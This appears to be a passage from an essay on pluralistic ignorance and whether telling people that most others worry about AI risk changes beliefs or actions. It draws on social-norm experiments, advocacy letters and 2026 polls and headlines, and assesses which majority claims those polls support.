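Strict social norms don't seem to prevent a correction from working. Gavrilets and colleagues conclude from their model that accurate information works best in cultures with flexible norms, while in strict ones it is more effective to make speaking up easier. Saudi Arabia has strict norms about women, yet the experiment there had a strong result. It may have worked because it gave men accurate information and also made it easy to act, since they could sign up without announcing it to anyone.

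It also shows that common knowledge isn't always necessary. The researchers told only half of the men the figure, and a man's other neighbours didn't know it, so he had no reason to think the whole neighbourhood had learned it was in the majority. Knowing that most men privately approved seems to have been enough for some husbands.

By these standards, talking about AI catastrophe shares some of the features that made the Saudi correction work. If a woman raised the subject at dinner, people whose respect she values would hear her, so fear of disapproval could be keeping her quiet. She could also easily raise it as soon as she learned the figure. Unlike the Hong Kong march, a conversation usually becomes easier when others are willing to join in. However, she would not have a figure for her own family.

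This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many ways. The Saudi study concerned a custom at the centre of family life. A man who has discussed with his wife for years whether she should work may be waiting for a reason to agree, while a person who rarely thinks about AI may have nothing more to say about it after learning that most people share her view.

### Answers to please the experimenter

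When researchers tell participants that most other people support a policy and then ask whether they support it too, participants can easily guess the answer the researchers want, and some may give it to be helpful. This is a serious concern for the experiment on future generations, which asked participants for their own opinions soon after showing them the graphs.

Andre and colleagues took more precautions. They first asked everyone to guess the figures and offered a $1 bonus for a guess within three points of the truth, so the correct figure looked like feedback rather than an attempt at persuasion. They also told people the survey was anonymous. Finally, they measured donations, because people are less likely to be polite when it costs them money, although here it cost them little.

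The results mostly fit a real change in belief, since the increase in donations came mainly from people who had guessed too low. But people who had guessed too high also gave slightly more. If the figure affected donations only by changing estimates, they should have given less, because they learned that fewer people shared the view than they had thought. Their increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the message may also have reminded people of what they ought to do.

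The size of the effect also leaves some room for an influence other than the estimate. Among people who weren't told the true figure, those whose estimate of the share who thought one should fight global warming was 10 points higher gave $6.50 more. Participants in the earlier survey underestimated that share by 18 points on average, so at that rate, fully correcting the error should have raised donations by about $12. The message raised them by $16, though the difference is modest and the calculation is rough.

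Experiments that found no effect give some reassurance that people in surveys don't generally just say what researchers want to hear. The German participants saw a page of graphics about how eager the public was for climate action, and the purpose can't have been hard to guess, yet they didn't report greener opinions.

In Hong Kong, politeness is an especially poor explanation, because students moved in opposite directions after seeing the same figure. In Saudi Arabia it can't be ruled out, since the husbands themselves reported whether their wives had applied for jobs. But a man would have had to remember the experiment and its purpose for months to give a misleading answer.

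### How long the effects last

Most of the experiments ended within minutes of the correction, but the German one followed people for two weeks and the Saudi one for up to five months. In Germany, people still had higher estimates of public support after two weeks but no longer expected parliament to act. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, the effect on families became visible only later, when wives applied for jobs.

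Barnfield and colleagues did not ask for estimates immediately after showing people the polls. The difference of 2 to 3 points may therefore be what remained of a much larger change, or people's estimates may never have changed much. Research they cite on other subjects suggests that the effects of correcting factual errors often fade quickly.

The Saudi effect may have lasted because it didn't depend on men remembering the figure. Signing up for the service led to job offers by phone, and a wife who had begun to look for work could continue without another message from the researchers. A correction about AI could also last if it started conversations. A woman who learned from one that her sister was worried too wouldn't need to remember the poll.

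People who are told the true figure only once may go back to judging others' worry by the silence around them. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in Tiede's experiments, told Milligan that people may need to hear about a norm repeatedly or experience it for themselves. She also suggested that visible behaviour, such as protesting, might encourage others more than private donations do. None of the experiments described here repeated its message over weeks, so their weak results don't show what a long campaign would achieve.

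## Telling the public that most people worry about AI

No experiment has repeated a message about public opinion for months, but news coverage of AI has come close. In September and October 2026, many outlets reported that most Americans were worried about AI. Some advocates of caution want to go further and make sure worried people know they are in the majority. Telling people this can help only if they don't already know it, and it could backfire if campaigners exaggerate the poll results.

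### The 2023 statement and later letters

The best-known attempt to end a silence about AI publicized the concern of experts and public figures, not that of the general public. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It hoped to open up discussion and create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures who take those risks seriously. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it also hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people consider respectable.

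A public list of names suits these aims. A computer scientist who worried in private could see that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and could assume that colleagues had seen the names too. The statement was only 22 words long, so people who disagreed about dates and remedies could all sign it.

However, a list of signatures is weak evidence of how common a view is, because nobody knows how many people would have refused to sign. A few hundred signatories could be most of a field or a small part of it. The statement could show a nervous researcher that worrying about AI was respectable, but not that most researchers shared the worry.

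Later letters included more specific demands. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Someone who worried about extinction but opposed a ban had no reason to sign. Signatures are therefore a poorer measure of how many people share the underlying worry when a letter demands more.

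The executives' names may also do little to persuade the public. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in Politico's September poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac University's poll that month, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust these leaders might find it more persuasive to learn that their neighbours are worried.

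### Polls as a campaign message

Campaigners have used polls mainly to influence politicians. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a critique of the movement's methods, describes citing polls that show bipartisan concern as one of the usual ways to lobby American policymakers. This could correct a senator's beliefs about voters, but a private briefing doesn't reach members of the public who are unaware that others share their worry.

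Advocates disagree about how much to involve the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the objections of the commentator Anton Leicht, who thinks the movement's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He worries that a badly run popular campaign could damage both, and that a broad coalition would eventually drop extinction from its demands. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and whoever organises voters will shape the result.

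John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that communicates about AI risk, doubts that the public needs much convincing about superintelligence. He thinks people need to believe "that they can make a difference". Knowing that most people worry about AI might help them believe this, since a cause with many supporters looks more winnable. But in March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, though nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Fear of standing out may have kept some people at home, but protests on almost any subject attract few people, and most Americans had more pressing concerns than AI.

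### The headlines of autumn 2026

News outlets reached far more people than any campaign, but their messages were not always accurate. In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents called the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. The Express Tribune's headline, that a majority of Americans "see risk", matched those answers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported them as fear, and Landymore's headline reported them as terror.

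International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) made a smaller change to Quinnipiac's result by replacing "concerned" with "fear". Nearly half of the people it counted as fearful had said they were only somewhat concerned.

*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on Chapman University's annual survey of American fears under a headline saying that Americans are "officially" more scared of AI than of a loved one getting cancer. The fears ranked third and seventh were of AI harming the political process and the economy, not of AI killing people. If the survey ranked fears by how many people reported them, the ranking also shows only that one fear is more common than another, not that it is stronger. The article did include a warning from Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, that the top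 ten "doesn't tell the full story".

Exaggerated headlines could create a new kind of pluralistic ignorance. Suppose a man who is somewhat concerned about AI reads that most Americans are terrified. He may conclude that he is unusually calm when his view is common, much as Princeton students wrongly thought they were unusually uncomfortable with drinking. If many people make this mistake, they will overestimate how many others are very worried and underestimate how many share their milder concern.

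### Whether the coverage has already narrowed a gap

Nobody can say whether the coverage has made Americans' estimates of how many others worry more accurate, because no published survey recorded those estimates before September 2026. They may already have been accurate. A poll today could measure current estimates but not recover earlier ones, because people can't reliably remember what they believed about public opinion in the summer.

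The headlines may not have had a large lasting effect. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) had reported majority concern more than three years earlier. Americans still greatly underestimated how common climate worry was after years of published polls, and the page of poll results in the German experiment raised most estimates only slightly. But Americans in the autumn of 2026 saw several polls in a few weeks, alongside alarming news about AI itself, and the experiments may have had small effects because they lacked this repetition.

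Rising estimates alone wouldn't prove that the gap had narrowed, because the news can also make more people worried. Suppose 60% of Americans were worried in the summer but the average guess was 45%, a gap of −15 points. If worry rose to 73% by October and the average guess rose to 55%, the gap would have grown to −18 points.

A pollster could measure the effect of future coverage by asking people every month, in the same words, whether they worry about AI and how many others they think do. When the next widely reported poll came out, the pollster could compare answers from just before and just after. Also asking people how common they think an unrelated opinion is, one that wasn't in the news, would help show whether their estimates had risen for everything.

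Even then, other events in the same week could explain a change in people's estimates. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning people to see an accurate headline, an exaggerated one or none, and asking for their estimates two weeks later. It should ask what share of the public would give each answer, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". If it asked only what share worry, a headline could appear to correct people's estimates when it had only led them to think everyone was very concerned.

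### What the polls support

A simple way to test a majority claim is to ask whether the people it counts would accept it as a description of themselves. Someone who told Quinnipiac she was somewhat concerned would probably accept that she is "concerned that AI could threaten human survival". She might well object to being called frightened, and she never said that she expects extinction. The table applies this test to claims that a campaign might make.

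| Claim about most Americans | Closest poll result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University) | Yes |
| They see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% (The Express Tribune, from Politico) | Yes |
| They want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% (Quinnipiac University) | Yes |
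| They are very concerned about human survival | 38% (Quinnipiac University) | No |
| They want to pause AI development | 48% (The Express Tribune, from Politico) | Not quite |
| They expect AI to cause extinction | 27% call it likely (Jain) | No |

The first claim is accurate only if it keeps the word "could". When YouGov asked in April 2026 about AI causing the end of the human race, 45% were concerned, so "most Americans fear extinction from AI" is less well supported than it sounds.

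The claim that most people *expect* extinction needs separate evidence, and the polls conflict. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while in Politico's poll, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, a column about a Yahoo/YouGov poll, said that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. But "one day" sets no deadline, and calling an event likely is different from saying it will happen. An advocate who cited that poll would have to quote its question and mention the lower figures from other polls.

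Campaigners on either side could mislead people with accurate numbers. An advocate of caution could cite Politico's results and write that nearly two thirds of Americans believe AI may destroy us all, without mentioning that the largest group among them called the risk moderate. An AI company could cite the same results and write that only 37% see a significant risk. Reporting all the answers, which takes one sentence, avoids both problems.

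People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Politico's respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries. When Quinnipiac gave people several options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A campaign that told people "the majority agrees with us" and then demanded a halt would be counting people who want something milder as supporters.

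Accuracy also matters for people who keep quiet for fear of seeming ignorant. If the woman at dinner says that most Americans expect AI to kill everyone, and her nephew looks up the poll, she will lose the kind of respect she was afraid of losing.

### A headcount is no evidence of danger

An obvious objection is that public worry doesn't make AI dangerous. A quarter of Americans told YouGov in 2023 that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and an invasion would have been no more likely if more people had said so.

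Majority opinion is sometimes good evidence. If 1,000 people each judged a yes-or-no question independently, and each had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each had only a 45% chance, the majority would almost always be wrong. Americans' opinions about AI are also far from independent, because many of them come from the same news stories about the same few experts. When many people worry because they read the same warning, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the warning itself.

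So a campaign can fairly use polls to tell people what others think, but not as evidence that AI is dangerous. In practice, it is hard to tell people the majority's view without also persuading them of it. The climate sceptics who gave more money after learning the majority's view may have taken it as a reason to change their minds. Campaigners could reduce this effect by adding that the public may be mistaken, though few would want to. They could also give the poll results only to people who already worry, who need no persuading about the danger and have the most use for the results.

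### Whose opinion matters

A national statistic may not reassure someone who cares mainly about what friends, colleagues or fellow Republicans think. Evidence about people's own peers, from Penn State and Saudi Arabia, supports this objection.

Campaigners could respond by giving people figures for smaller groups. In Politico's poll, most Harris voters and most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so campaigners could truthfully tell each side that most of its own voters see that risk. Figures for a town are harder to get, because a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points. But in an office of 30, an organiser could ask everyone anonymously and announce the result.

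The risk is that the local figure may be low. Grace wrote that an event creating common knowledge could speed up action on AI, provided people turned out to think that acting was acceptable. An honest organiser would have to announce the figure even in an office where five of 30 people worry, and those five would learn that they really are in a minority.

Sherman wants ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, which would show their neighbours, without a poll, that somebody they know is worried. But this depends on people who are willing to speak first, and they have the least need for reassurance that others worry too.

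### Partisan sorting

Publicising that most people worry about AI could also lead people to associate the worry with one party. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that worries about AI "cross party lines", but also that 67% of adults disapprove of how President Trump is handling AI. If campaigners combine those two results in one message, a Republican might hear an attack on the president and decide that worrying about AI is for Democrats.

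Concern about AI has already begun to divide along political lines without such a campaign. Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern in data from October 2025. By September 2026, YouGov found liberals clearly more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and in another YouGov poll Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. These surveys asked different questions, so they don't show exactly when the gap opened. But campaigners can no longer accurately say that every kind of worry is equally common in both parties.

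The choice of figure therefore matters. Telling conservatives that 44% of them are concerned about AI ending humanity might discourage those who are worried, while telling them that 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk in Politico's poll might encourage them. Both figures are true, but reporting only the encouraging one comes close to misleading people. Before running a large campaign, advocates could test several messages, including one with no figure, on random groups from each party and check whether any message widens the gap between the parties.

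### The same method can promote AI

AI companies could also correct people's beliefs about what others think of AI. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI*, the 2026 study of how people misjudge others' enthusiasm, suggests in its abstract that correcting such beliefs may promote acceptance of AI. A company could tell hesitant customers that they underestimate how much other people like AI, just as an advocate could tell worried people that others worry too.

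Both messages can be accurate, and a person who heard both would know more about the public than a person who heard neither, so this is no argument against giving people true figures. But people may not hear both equally often. A network of political groups that supports the AI industry has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. If each side publicises only the majority that suits it, the better-funded side could leave people with a misleading picture of public opinion, even though every figure is correct. Pollsters and journalists are better placed than campaigners to prevent this, because they can report enthusiasm and worry from the same survey in the same story.
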